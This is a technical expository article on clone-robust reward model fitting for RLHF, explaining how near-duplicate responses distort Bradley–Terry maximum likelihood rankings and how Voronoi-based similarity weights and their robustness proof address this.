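# Similarity-weighted maximum likelihood for clone-robust reward learning

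## Why do near-duplicate responses change what a reward model learns?

Similarity-weighted maximum likelihood is a method for fitting reward models, the scoring functions that developers use to steer language models towards responses people prefer. Developers fit these models to human choices between pairs of responses, and the fitted scores depend on how often each kind of answer occurs among the responses compared. Adding a reworded copy of one answer can change the scores of quite different answers and even reverse their ranking. The method counters this by giving a response less weight when the data contains many others like it, so that a group of near-copies counts about as much as one response. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed the main version in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* after proving that the ordinary, unweighted fit has this weakness.

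The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes responses to a prompt, and an annotator sees two of them and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices from many annotators, then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to pick one of two answers than to rank a long list or write a good answer themselves. However, annotators often disagree, and a reward model gives each response only one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey by researchers including Halpern, Micha, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, argues that fitting a single score to conflicting judgments aggregates preferences, much as an election does, even when developers think of it as plain statistical estimation.

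### The Bradley–Terry model and the standard fit

Take one prompt and a finite set M of m responses to it. Write p(x ≻ y) for the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ties these shares to rewards:

p(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x) is the reward of x, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If their rewards differ by ln 10, about 2.3, the better response has a 10 in 11 chance, and if they differ by ln 100, it has a 100 in 101 chance. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction.

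Maximum likelihood estimation picks the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. In the form that Procaccia and colleagues use, the fitted rewards minimize

− Σ p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ r(x)²

where the sum with the logarithm runs over all ordered pairs of responses in M and the sum of squares over all single responses. The squares are a penalty on large rewards, of strength λ > 0. Without it a best fit may not exist: if one response won every comparison, raising its reward would improve the likelihood for ever. With it there is exactly one solution. "Standard MLE" will mean this fit, in which every response counts equally.

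The theory makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that each response has its own free score, whereas real reward models are neural networks that compute a score from the text. The second is that the dataset is *representative*, meaning that the observed win rates equal the true win rates in the population of annotators. Real datasets often hold only one comparison per pair. Any failure under these assumptions is therefore not caused by scarce data or a weak network.

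If annotators fall into several types, each with its own rewards and each obeying Bradley–Terry, the observed win rate for a pair is an average of the types' probabilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single Bradley–Terry model can represent such a mixture in general. The comparisons also don't contain enough information to recover the average reward across annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows why with two responses, a and b, and annotators who always pick the one they value more. Everyone values a at 0. In one population, half the annotators value b at 3 and half at −1; in another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split evenly between a and b, but the average value of b is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. A reward model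 fitted to these comparisons must therefore combine conflicting choices by some rule other than averaging the annotators' rewards.

### The fit ranks responses by average win rate

The algebra of the standard MLE reveals the rule. At the minimum, the slope of the objective with respect to each reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and p(y ≻ x) = 1 − p(x ≻ y), so the terms that involve r(x) reduce to

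Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y)] + λ r(x) = 0

with the sum over all y in M. (The term for y = x vanishes, because a response "beats" itself half the time by convention and σ(0) is one half.) Dividing by m and rearranging gives

(1/m) Σ p(x ≻ y) = (1/m) Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/m) r(x)

The left-hand side is the *average win rate* of x, the probability that x beats a response drawn at random from M. Procaccia and colleagues give the last term as λr(x), but it should be (λ/m)r(x) because their objective sums over the pairs instead of averaging them. This correction doesn't change the ranking.

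Replacing r(x) on the right-hand side with a variable t gives a function of t that is the same for every response in M. Each of its terms increases with t, so the whole function does too. Ordering the responses by fitted reward therefore gives the same ranking as ordering them by average win rate.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Lester Ford did so in 1957, and later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the win rates come from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward models for language models and made explicit what it implies for disagreement. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input,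 such as who the annotator was or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful response. They proved that the fit combines choices across hidden contexts by average win rate.

Voting theorists call this quantity the Borda score. On each ballot, a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it, and the rescaled total is its average win rate against its rivals. The rule favours broadly acceptable candidates over those with both strong supporters and strong opponents. Because the average counts each response in M once, every score also depends on which other responses are in M.

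### Exact clones and near-clones

Similarity between responses is usually measured with an embedding, a map from texts to vectors in which distance is meant to track dissimilarity. An *exact clone* of a response has the same embedding as the original, and a *near-clone* has an embedding within a small distance ε of it. Replacing one adjective with a synonym would typically produce a near-clone. Procaccia and colleagues assume that any annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a constant K times the distance between their embeddings. Every annotator therefore gives an exact clone the same reward as the original, and a near-clone almost the same reward.

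Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model asked the same question repeatedly tends to return to a few basic answers, producing near-clones that differ in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in M therefore depends at least as much on how somebody sampled and filtered the responses as on what people want. Procaccia and colleagues mention adversarial manipulation as another source of imbalance.

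Elections have a similar problem. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined a set of clones as a group of candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between two of its members. The *independence of clones* criterion requires that, after one clone is removed, the same candidate still wins if the original winner was an outsider, and one of the remaining clones wins if the original winner was a clone.

Borda's rule fails this criterion. Procaccia and colleagues set a stricter one than Tideman's for reward models, because training uses the whole reward function. Adding a clone should not change any existing response's reward, and adding a near-clone should change those rewards only slightly. The standard MLE fails even the weaker requirement that the top response stay on top.

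### A copy that changes the winner

Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c, and a population of three types. Each type follows Bradley–Terry with these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 |
| b | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 |
| c | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Type 1 likes a best, type 2 likes c best and type 3 likes b best. For the contest between a and b, types 1 and 2 each choose a with probability 10/11, because in both cases a leads by ln 10. Type 3 chooses a with probability only 1/101. Weighting the types by their shares gives 0.4 × 0.909 + 0.3 × 0.909 + 0.3 × 0.010, or about 0.64. The other win rates follow in the same way:

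| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Sum for a, b, c | Sum after one copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With three responses, a has the highest sum and therefore the highest fitted reward. Adding an exact clone of c puts b first, even though the annotators' opinions and the win rates between the original responses are unchanged.

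One copy of c is enough to put b ahead of a, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats it only 45% of the time (see the column for c). Each copy therefore adds about 0.19 more to b's sum than to a's, which exceeds a's original lead of 0.09. Response c stays last, but its copy acts as an extra opponent and helps whichever response does best against it.

By the same arithmetic, adding copies of a response can push it out of first place, so duplicating an answer does not reliably raise its rank. In this example, c beats a 55% of the time, while a wins only 50% of the time against its own copies. If the set has five copies of a and one each of b and c, that is enough to put c narrowly ahead of a.

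The paper's counterexample shows only that the ranking changes. Solving the first-order conditions for a negligible penalty gives rewards of 0.12 for a, 0.00 for b and −0.12 for c before the copy is added, and 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09 after. These changes are small, but training the language model can magnify them. In the standard formulation, which Halpern and colleagues set out, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(β r), where a larger β favours high rewards more strongly. At β = 20, for example, training would multiply the odds of a against b by about 11 under the rewards fitted without the copy, but divide them by about 7 under the rewards fitted with it.

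The example uses an exact clone, which is a near-clone for every ε, so the standard MLE fails however small ε is. The problem can also occur with an inexact copy. If the new response is at distance ε from c, each annotator's reward for it differs from the reward for c by at most Kε. The logistic function has slope at most 1/4, so the new response's win rates differ from those of c by at most Kε/4. With an exact copy, b leads a by about 0.10, so b stays ahead whenever Kε is below roughly 0.2.

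### Why disagreement matters

The difference between the summed win rates of x and y is the sum of p(x ≻ z) − p(y ≻ z) over all opponents z, and each copy of an opponent adds its term again. If x is ahead, copying z can reverse the order only if y does better than x against z. If every term has the same sign, no number of copies can reverse the order. In the example the signs differ, because a does better than b against a and b but worse against c.

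With a single type of annotator who obeys Bradley–Terry, the signs cannot differ, because if x has a higher true reward than y, then σ(r(x) − r(z)) exceeds σ(r(y) − r(z)) for every z. Without a penalty (λ = 0), the fit recovers the same reward gaps, not just the same ranking, with or without clones. This is because the true rewards satisfy the first-order conditions exactly. Each bracket in the sum is zero, whichever responses M contains and however many copies there are.

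A penalty changes this a little. Summing the conditions over all responses shows that the penalized rewards must average zero over M, so adding a copy of a poor response shifts all the rewards up. The gaps between rewards also change slightly, because there are more comparisons while λ stays the same. The upward shift doesn't affect the trained language model, which depends only on the gaps.

Clones distort the learned rewards when no single set of rewards can reproduce the win rates. In the a, b, c population, for example, a beats b at odds of about 1.77 to 1, and b beats c at the same odds. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain, so a should beat c about 76% of the time, but it wins only 45%. The fit has to compromise among these win rates, and each additional copy of c gives comparisons against c more weight. Disagreement among annotators produces this kind of misfit, but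 so could a single annotator whose criteria shift.

Some disagreement among annotators is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard fit ranks responses by average value if individual departures from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild further condition. In their proof, a response with a higher average does at least as well against every third response as one with a lower average, and this is exactly the condition under which copies cannot reverse the order of the two. The independence assumption suits random noise in judgment much better than it suits a population divided into camps, where an annotator's view of one response is a good predictor of their view of another.

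More data does not fix the misfit. Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and also follows the Borda order. In one of their examples, two equally common types of annotator judge three responses. One type gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average reward than the first, 5 against 4.5, and the two are almost level in direct comparison. But the first response beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. When the third response's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, with the other two sampled equally often, the learned order of the first two flips. Adding a single copy of the third response would increase its share by roughly the same amount. The flip would occur even with unlimited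 comparisons of every pair, because it depends on how often each response serves as an opponent.

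## How does the weighted likelihood work?

Under the standard MLE, the make-up of M determines how much each kind of response counts as an opponent. Procaccia and colleagues use distances in the embedding space to set these shares instead. Their weighted MLE has five steps:

1. Embed every response in M as a vector.
2. Choose a reference space S, a bounded region of the embedding space that stands for all possible responses.
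3. Give each response a weight equal to the share of S that lies closer to it than to any other response in M.
4. Multiply each comparison term of the likelihood by the weights of both its responses, and each penalty term by the weight of its single response.
5. Find the rewards that minimize the resulting objective.

### Voronoi weights

The part of S that lies nearest to a given response is the response's Voronoi cell, and its share of the total volume is the response's Voronoi weight. Formally,

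w(y) = (1/|S|) ∫ 1[y is nearest to s] / n(s) ds

where the integral runs over all points s in S, |S| is the volume of S, and n(s) is the number of responses that tie for nearest to s. Distance is ordinary Euclidean distance. Halpern and colleagues give an equivalent definition: draw a point uniformly at random from S and assign it to the nearest response, breaking ties at random. The weight of y is the probability that y receives the point. The weights therefore sum to one.

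Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional embeddings. S is the unit square, and M contains responses at three of its corners: (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). They then add a near-clone of (1,1) at (0.9,1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |
| Group weight of (1,1) and (0.9,1) | 0.375 | 0.420 |

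The border between (1,1) and the new point is the vertical line at 0.95, halfway between them. This leaves (1,1) with a strip 0.05 wide and 0.5 high, an area of 0.025. The new point gets nearly all the rest of (1,1)'s old cell. Some other weighting schemes avoid this uneven split. The new point also takes 0.035 from (0,0) and 0.010 from (1,0), because it is a little closer to the middle of the square than (1,1) is.

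The group weight rises by 0.045, whereas the group's share would rise from a third to a half if every response counted equally. The other two responses lose less weight the closer the new response is to (1,1). If it is an exact copy, they lose none, because every point in the old cell is then tied between the two copies, which get 0.1875 each.

### Why the weights enter as a product

The weighted MLE minimizes

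− Σ w(x) w(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

with the same sums as in the standard fit. As long as λ and every weight are positive, exactly one set of rewards minimizes it.

If one response has k versions and another has l, there are k × l comparisons between them. In one construction, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) duplicates every candidate with a slight perturbation. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that this replaces each original comparison with four nearly identical ones and adds a nearly constant term for the comparison of each candidate with its own copy. If each response splits its weight equally with its copy, each of the four comparisons has a quarter of the original weight, so together they count as much as the original did.

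Multiplying the two weights in a comparison prevents copies of an alternative from making it count for more as an opponent. Adding them would not. Suppose a, b and c each have weight 1/3, and an exact copy of c takes half of c's weight. With products, the comparison of a with c has weight 1/9 before the copy is added. Afterwards there are two such comparisons with weight 1/18 each, so their total is still 1/9. With sums, the total would rise from 2/3 to 1, while the comparison of a with b would stay at 2/3.

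Each term in the penalty involves only one response, so it needs only one weight. Two copies of c with the same reward r each contribute r²/6, which adds up to the r²/3 that c contributed alone.

### The ranking by weighted average win rate

Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to r(x) to zero gives

w(x) · { Σ w(y) [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y)] + λ r(x) } = 0

with the sum over all y in M. The factor w(x) appears in every term, so it cancels. Rearranging gives

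Σ w(y) p(x ≻ y) = Σ w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ r(x)

The left-hand side is the *weighted average win rate* of x, which is the probability that x beats the response nearest to a random point of S. Procaccia and colleagues conclude, by the same argument as for the standard fit, that the weighted MLE ranks responses by weighted average win rate. Their λr(x) needs no correction here because the weights sum to one.

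Halpern and colleagues prove the ranking result for any probability distribution over opponents when there is no penalty. The equal shares of the standard MLE and the Voronoi weights are both such distributions.

Because w(x) cancels, a low weight reduces a response's influence as an opponent of other responses but does not directly lower its own reward. A response with hundreds of near-copies can still rank first if it beats most of the alternatives. This also depends on weighting the penalty term. With an unweighted penalty, the last term would be λr(x)/w(x), which would pull the rewards of low-weight responses towards zero more strongly and could break the ranking by win rate.

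Weighting changes the result in the example with a, b and c. The example doesn't specify an embedding, so suppose the three responses have equal cells. After someone adds the copy, a and b still have weight 1/3 each, and c and its copy have 1/6 each. The weighted average win rates are 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c and its copy, so a wins again. With a negligible penalty, the rewards for a, b and c are 0.12, 0.00 and −0.12 with or without the copy.

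The order of a and b depends on the weight of c. The win rate of a is 0.139 higher than that of b against opponents a and b, but 0.189 lower against c. Response a is therefore ahead whenever the group weight of c is below 0.139/(0.139 + 0.189), or about 0.425. If every response counts equally, copying c raises its share from a third to a half, which is above this threshold and puts b ahead.

With Voronoi weights, the order depends on how much of S lies near c. If c's cell filled half of S, b would rank first whether or not c had copies. The weighted MLE keeps the number of exact copies from affecting the result, but it does not establish that a should rank first.

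An inexact copy changes the result slightly. Suppose a is at (0,0), b at (1,0) and c at (1,1) in the unit square, and a near-copy of c is added at (0.9,1) that annotators judge exactly as they judge c. The lead of a over b in weighted average win rate falls from 0.016 to 0.0015, because the group weight is 0.420, just below the 0.425 at which a and b would tie. Procaccia and colleagues prove that such changes vanish as a clone approaches its original, but a clone at a fixed distance can still flip a close ranking.

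### An approximation to a fit over all of S

Procaccia and colleagues also derive the weighted objective in a second way. If S contains every possible response, a natural target is the standard fit over all of S, with every pair of points compared. Nobody can collect that data, so they assign each point the comparisons and reward of the nearest response in M. They prove that the resulting objective is exactly the weighted one.

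The random-draw definition of the weights makes the proof easy to follow. Suppose we draw two points independently from S, replace each with its nearest response in M, and compute the loss for that pair. The probability of getting x first and y second is w(x) w(y), so the expected loss is the comparison part of the objective. The penalty involves only one response at a time, so it takes one draw and the penalty for x is weighted by w(x).

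The accuracy of this approximation depends on how far the points of S are from the responses in M. If an annotator's rewards change by at most K per unit of distance, replacing two points with responses at distances d₁ and d₂ changes their win rate by at most K(d₁ + d₂)/4. In a space with over a thousand dimensions, most of S may be so far from every response that this bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing. The whole-space reading therefore explains the form of the objective better than it supports any claim about the rewards that a complete dataset would give. This reading also makes the result depend on which texts S includes.

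### Equal weights and the penalty

If all m responses have weight 1/m, the weighted objective becomes

(1/m²) · { − Σ p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (mλ/2) Σ r(x)² }

The expression in braces is the standard objective with a penalty of mλ instead of λ. With equal weights, the weighted fit therefore matches a standard fit with penalty λ only if its own penalty is set to λ/m. Procaccia and colleagues describe the equal-weight case as a scaled version of the standard MLE with the same solution, which is true only after this rescaling.

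The difference can be large. For small rewards, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, and the first-order condition gives approximately

r(x) ≈ (weighted average win rate − 1/2) / (1/4 + λ)

The standard fit uses λ/m where the weighted fit uses λ. With 1,000 responses and λ = 0.25, the penalty halves the rewards in the weighted fit but reduces those in the standard fit by only about 0.1%. An experiment that ran both methods at the same λ would therefore mix the effects of the weights and the stronger shrinkage. Procaccia and colleagues do not report a value of λ for their experiment.

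Another advantage of the weighted form is that its weights always sum to one, so the balance between comparisons and penalty stays the same as M grows, unlike in the standard fit.

### Estimating the weights by random sampling

Statisticians have long used Voronoi cells to measure how crowded a region is, since cells are smaller where the data is denser. *An Efficient and Continuous Voronoi Density Estimator* (2022) traces the idea to Ord in 1978 and lists applications to neurons, photons and stars. Those applications needed only a few dimensions. In *Voronoi Density Estimator for High-Dimensional Data*, Polianskii, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) explain that beyond two or three dimensions, cells become too complex to compute exactly, and they propose numerical approximations. Cells at the edge of the data can also extend to infinity, but a bounded S cuts them off.

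The random-draw definition lets us estimate the weights by drawing n points uniformly from S, finding the nearest response to each, and using each response's share of the points as its weight. If the true weight is w, the standard error of the estimate is √(w(1 − w)/n).

Procaccia and colleagues drew 100,000 points for a dataset of about 2,000 responses, about 50 per response. The relative error is about 14% for a response of average weight. *High-Dimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Tensor Regression with Rank Determination and Adaptive Sampling* (2021), which estimates cell volumes in the same way for a different purpose, uses 100 points per cell. At that rate, the 2,000 responses would need 200,000 points, and the error would be about 10%.

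A group's total weight is easier to estimate than the individual weights within it. If 20 near-clones share 1% of S, the group gets about 1,000 of the 100,000 points, so the relative error of its weight is only about 3%.

Very small cells are harder to handle because they may receive none of the points. A response whose true weight is 1/100,000 has a 37% chance of this. Its estimated weight is then zero, which removes its comparisons and its penalty from the objective. If every response has its own free reward, nothing determines the reward of such a response. A neural network would still score it, but only by extrapolating from other responses. Procaccia and colleagues give no rule for this case. A small minimum weight would keep every response in the fit, but it could bring back the original problem. A thousand copies with a minimum weight of 1/100,000 each would add up to 1% of the total,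 however little of S they occupy.

### When annotators never compare most pairs

The theory assumes that annotators compare every pair in M at least once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that reward-modelling datasets fall far short of this. They typically use each response in just one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons or more. Public chatbot leaderboards easily meet that requirement, and the paper describes one that ranked 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons.

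The usual solution is to fit a single function that computes a reward from a response's embedding, so that each comparison also provides information about similar responses. Springall did this with a linear function in 1973, and developers now use neural networks. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the true reward function is smooth enough. Their proof assumes all choices come from a single Bradley–Terry model, so it does not cover the disagreement that makes clones harmful.

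The weighted objective has a natural counterpart in this setting. For each recorded choice of x over y, the loss is

− w(x) w(y) log σ(r(x) − r(y))

where r is now the network's output. If the developer pairs responses at random, the product of weights still works on average. A group of k versions and a group of l versions then meet in proportion to k × l, and dividing each group's weight among its members cancels this factor.

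Without random pairing, the cancellation can fail. In the unit-square example, the comparison of (0,0) with (1,1) has weight 0.141 before the near-clone is added. If annotators then compare (0,0) with both (1,1) and its near-clone, the two comparisons have a total weight of 0.143. If the dataset still contains only the old comparison, its weight falls to 0.0085, about 6% of what it was, because most of the weight has shifted to the near-clone, which has no comparisons in the dataset.

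Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar responses into "meta-alternatives" and treating each cluster as one response. Each cluster then takes part in more comparisons than a single response would. Some clusters may still be near-clones of one another, so the weights remain useful. They do not resolve how the choice of clusters affects the result.

A shared function also weakens the ranking theorem, which relies on every response having its own free reward. In a network, changing the score of one response changes the scores of others, so the first-order condition no longer holds for each response separately. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted model can then rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the other. This can happen with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded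 parameters. Their theorems concern the unweighted loss, and no corresponding result shows that similarity weights prevent such reversals.

### When annotators compare some pairs more often than others

The objective of Procaccia and colleagues uses the share of comparisons that x wins against y, so it doesn't matter whether annotators compared the two once or a hundred times. Training code usually adds up the loss over individual choices, and then it does matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the average gap between true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears in the data. (They measure the gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

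Applying similarity weights to individual choices gives each pair a total weight of w(x) w(y) q(x, y), where q(x, y) is the pair's share of all comparisons. Dividing each term by q(x, y) restores the intended objective. This correction makes the fit noisier, because a pair compared once then counts as much as a pair compared ten times, whose win rate is much better measured. If every response appears only once, q cannot be usefully estimated for individual pairs. A developer could instead estimate it for pairs of clusters, for example from how often answers about food are compared with answers about art.

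Reweighting cannot replace comparisons that were never made. If M falls into two parts and no annotator compares a response in one with a response in the other, the comparisons contain no information about the reward gap between the parts, and the penalty alone determines that gap when rewards are free. Pukdee and colleagues define *connectivity*, a measure of how well comparisons link the responses, and their bound on the estimation error grows as connectivity falls. They also trained reward models on four public preference datasets and tested them on data from one of these, UltraFeedback. A model trained on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity to the test data, reached 78% accuracy. Two safety-oriented datasets with much lower connectivity gave 74% and 75%, although their fitted rewards were further apart. UltraFeedback gave the best result, 82%, with lower connectivity than SHP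 but larger reward gaps, so connectivity is only part of the explanation.

### When the data span many prompts

The weights described so far apply to responses to one prompt, which is how Halpern and colleagues state the theory. A developer with many prompts can compute separate weights for each. This has little value when a prompt has only two responses, because there is only one pair to compare and the weights only determine how much the prompt counts. The product of the two weights is 0.25 if the pair splits S evenly and 0.09 if it splits S 90 to 10. Separate weights also don't correct for near-duplicate prompts, each of which adds its full set of comparisons to the training of a shared network.

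Procaccia and colleagues also mention treating each combination of question and answer as one alternative. A single embedding then covers both, and rewordings of a question become near-clones too. Annotators would still compare only answers to the same question, so most pairs of alternatives would have no data. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar robustness results to hold anyway.

The product of weights needs an adjustment first, as a simple case shows. Suppose the dataset contains one question in two wordings with identical embeddings, and the same answers to each. Each answer has half the weight it would have if the question appeared once, so each comparison has a quarter of the weight. There are twice as many comparisons, so their total weight halves, while the total penalty weight is unchanged. With free rewards, the fit therefore pulls the rewards for this question towards zero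 as if λ had doubled. In a shared network, the question's comparisons count half as much as they would without the second wording.

This loss occurs because there are no comparisons between the two wordings. Dividing each product w(x) w(y) by W, the summed weight of all answers to the same wording, corrects it. The comparisons for one wording then have a total weight proportional to W, so two wordings with half the weight each add up to the original amount. Procaccia and colleagues do not discuss such a correction.

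In principle, annotators could also supply the missing comparisons. Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to restrict comparisons to answers to the same prompt, because a reward function over embeddings can learn from any pair. Annotators would then have to judge whether one answer serves its prompt better than another answer serves a different prompt.

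## What does the robustness guarantee promise, and why does it hold?

The guarantee concerns what happens to the fitted rewards as a near-clone approaches its original. Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method *robust to approximate clones* if, for every finite set M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever someone adds a response x′ within distance ε of some x in M,

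- the new fit gives x and x′ rewards that differ by at most δ, and
- the reward of every response already in M changes by at most δ.

The weighted MLE meets both conditions. The standard MLE meets the first, because two responses with nearly the same win rates get nearly the same reward, but it fails the second, as the example with a, b and c showed. An exact clone is within every ε of the original response, so adding one must leave all existing rewards unchanged if the method is robust.

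### The assumptions

The proof uses the earlier assumption that each annotator's rewards change by at most K per unit of distance (*Lipschitz continuity*), which keeps a clone's win rates within Kε/4 of its original's. Halpern and colleagues apply the condition directly to the population's win rates, which also covers annotators who do not follow Bradley–Terry. Both versions rule out a copy that annotators reliably prefer to its original. For example, a copy that corrects one misspelt word might win 100% of comparisons with the original, however close their embeddings are, whereas an exact clone would win 50%.

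The guarantee requires the dataset to be representative both before and after a near-copy is added. Procaccia and colleagues argue that stability would not be desirable otherwise. If the recorded win rates are poor estimates, comparisons with a near-copy add useful information that should change the rewards.

Each response must also have its own free reward, and the penalty strength λ must be positive. S must have a finite, positive volume, because the weights are shares of that volume. S must also stay the same when the clone is added. A developer who defines S as the smallest box around the data breaks this condition whenever a new response falls outside the old box.

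### The published proof

Adding a near-clone changes the weights, the set of responses and the win rates. Procaccia and colleagues make these changes one at a time:

1. **Change the weights.** Keep the old set M, but give each response its new weight, and give x the new group weight of x and x′ together. For a fixed M, each weight changes by at most a constant times ε.
2. **Add the clone.** Divide the group weight between x and x′ as the new Voronoi cells do, but let x′ borrow the win rates of x. The two then satisfy the same first-order condition and get the same reward. Every other response faces the same weighted mix of opponents as before, so no reward changes.
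3. **Change the win rates.** Replace the borrowed win rates of x′ with its true ones, which differ by at most Kε/4.

The second step is exact. The other two rely on the objective curving upwards around its minimum. Each changes the objective by at most Cε, for some constant C, over the relevant range of rewards. The objective's curvature is at least λ times the smallest weight of any response. If the curvature is at least m, moving a distance t from the minimum raises the objective by at least mt²/2, so a change of Cε in the objective can move the minimum by only about √(Cε/m). Adding up the steps gives a total change in rewards of order √ε, so the proof sets ε to a constant times δ², where the constant depends on M.

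### A gap in the last step

In the third step, the objective already includes the clone, so its curvature depends on the smallest weight after adding the clone. Procaccia and colleagues instead use the smallest weight before adding the clone and treat it as a constant, but the smallest weight after adding the clone can shrink along with ε.

In the unit square, suppose the clone of (1,1) sits at (1 − ε, 1). The original keeps a strip ε/2 wide and half a unit high, so its weight is ε/4 and the guaranteed curvature falls to λε/4. A change of Cε in the value of the objective can then move the minimum by up to √(8C/λ), which does not shrink with ε. The argument as written therefore does not show that the reward of (1,1) settles down as the clone approaches.

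The theorem is still correct. The curvature is low only in the directions of low-weight responses, so the published argument can be adapted for all the others. A different argument works for the low-weight responses, because a response's own weight cancels out of its first-order condition.

### A direct bound

The following argument uses that cancellation. It does not come from the published papers. For any response y, the first-order condition is

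λ r(y) = Σ w(z) [p(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))]

with the sum over all responses z. Write r for the rewards before the clone arrives and r′ for those after, and count r(x) as the clone's old reward. Now take the response y, possibly the clone itself, whose reward changes most. Suppose it rises by D (the argument for a fall is the same with the signs reversed).

No other reward rose by more than D, so the lead of y over each opponent is at least as large as it was. The σ terms for y have therefore grown or stayed the same, and they enter with a minus sign, so they cannot have helped to raise its reward. Only two other changes can account for the increase of λD on the left-hand side:

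- **The group weights changed.** Let Δ be the sum of the absolute changes in group weight over the original responses. Each square bracket lies between −1 and 1, so this contributes at most Δ.
- **The clone has its own win rates.** They differ from those of x by at most Kε/4, so this contributes at most Kε/4.

Hence every old reward changes by at most

(Δ + Kε/4) / λ

Subtracting the first-order condition for x′ from the one for x shows in the same way that their new rewards differ by at most Kε/(4λ). If M is fixed and its responses are distinct, Δ is at most a constant times ε, so both bounds shrink in proportion to ε. This is faster than the √ε rate in the published proof.

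In the unit square, the changes in group weight add up to a Δ of about 0.09. With a, b and c at the same corners as before, some annotators' rewards for neighbouring corners differ by ln 100, so K is at least 4.6. With K = 4.6 and ε = 0.1, Kε/4 is about 0.115.

| Change in any old reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change possible between any two fits | 1 | 10 |
| Bound with K = 4.6 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
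| Bound if annotators judge the clone exactly as they judge c | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| The same bound, multiplied by the largest misfit | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Actual largest change in that case | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The first row follows from the first-order condition for the top response. The top response's fitted chance of beating any opponent is at least one half, so its reward is at most 1/(2λ). By the same reasoning, the lowest reward is at least −1/(2λ). The bound is therefore informative only when Δ + Kε/4 is well below 1.

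The bound without the misfit is loose because it allows each bracket to be as large as 1. A bracket is the gap between an observed win rate and the win rate the old rewards predict, and no gap in this example exceeds 0.14. Multiplying Δ by the largest gap gives the fourth row, which is much closer to the actual change. When one set of rewards reproduces the win rates well, these gaps are small, so changing the group weights has little effect.

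As λ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, but the actual change in the example levels off at about 0.045. When annotators have compared every pair, the likelihood itself limits how far the rewards can move, and the bound doesn't account for this.

### Stable group weights are enough

The direct argument works for any positive weights that sum to one and does not use Voronoi cells. Any such weighting scheme is therefore robust if adding a near-clone barely changes its group weights. The division of weight within a group does not matter, even when it is as uneven as the split between (1,1) and its clone.

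Equal weights fail this test. In the example with a, b and c, copying c gives a Δ of 1/3, no matter how close the copy is. In a set of 2,000 responses, one copy gives a Δ of only about 0.001, far less than the 0.09 that Voronoi weights give in the unit square. Equal weights are mainly a problem when there are many copies. Adding a thousand copies of one response to the set of 2,000 would raise its group's share from 0.05% to 33%, for a Δ of about 0.67.

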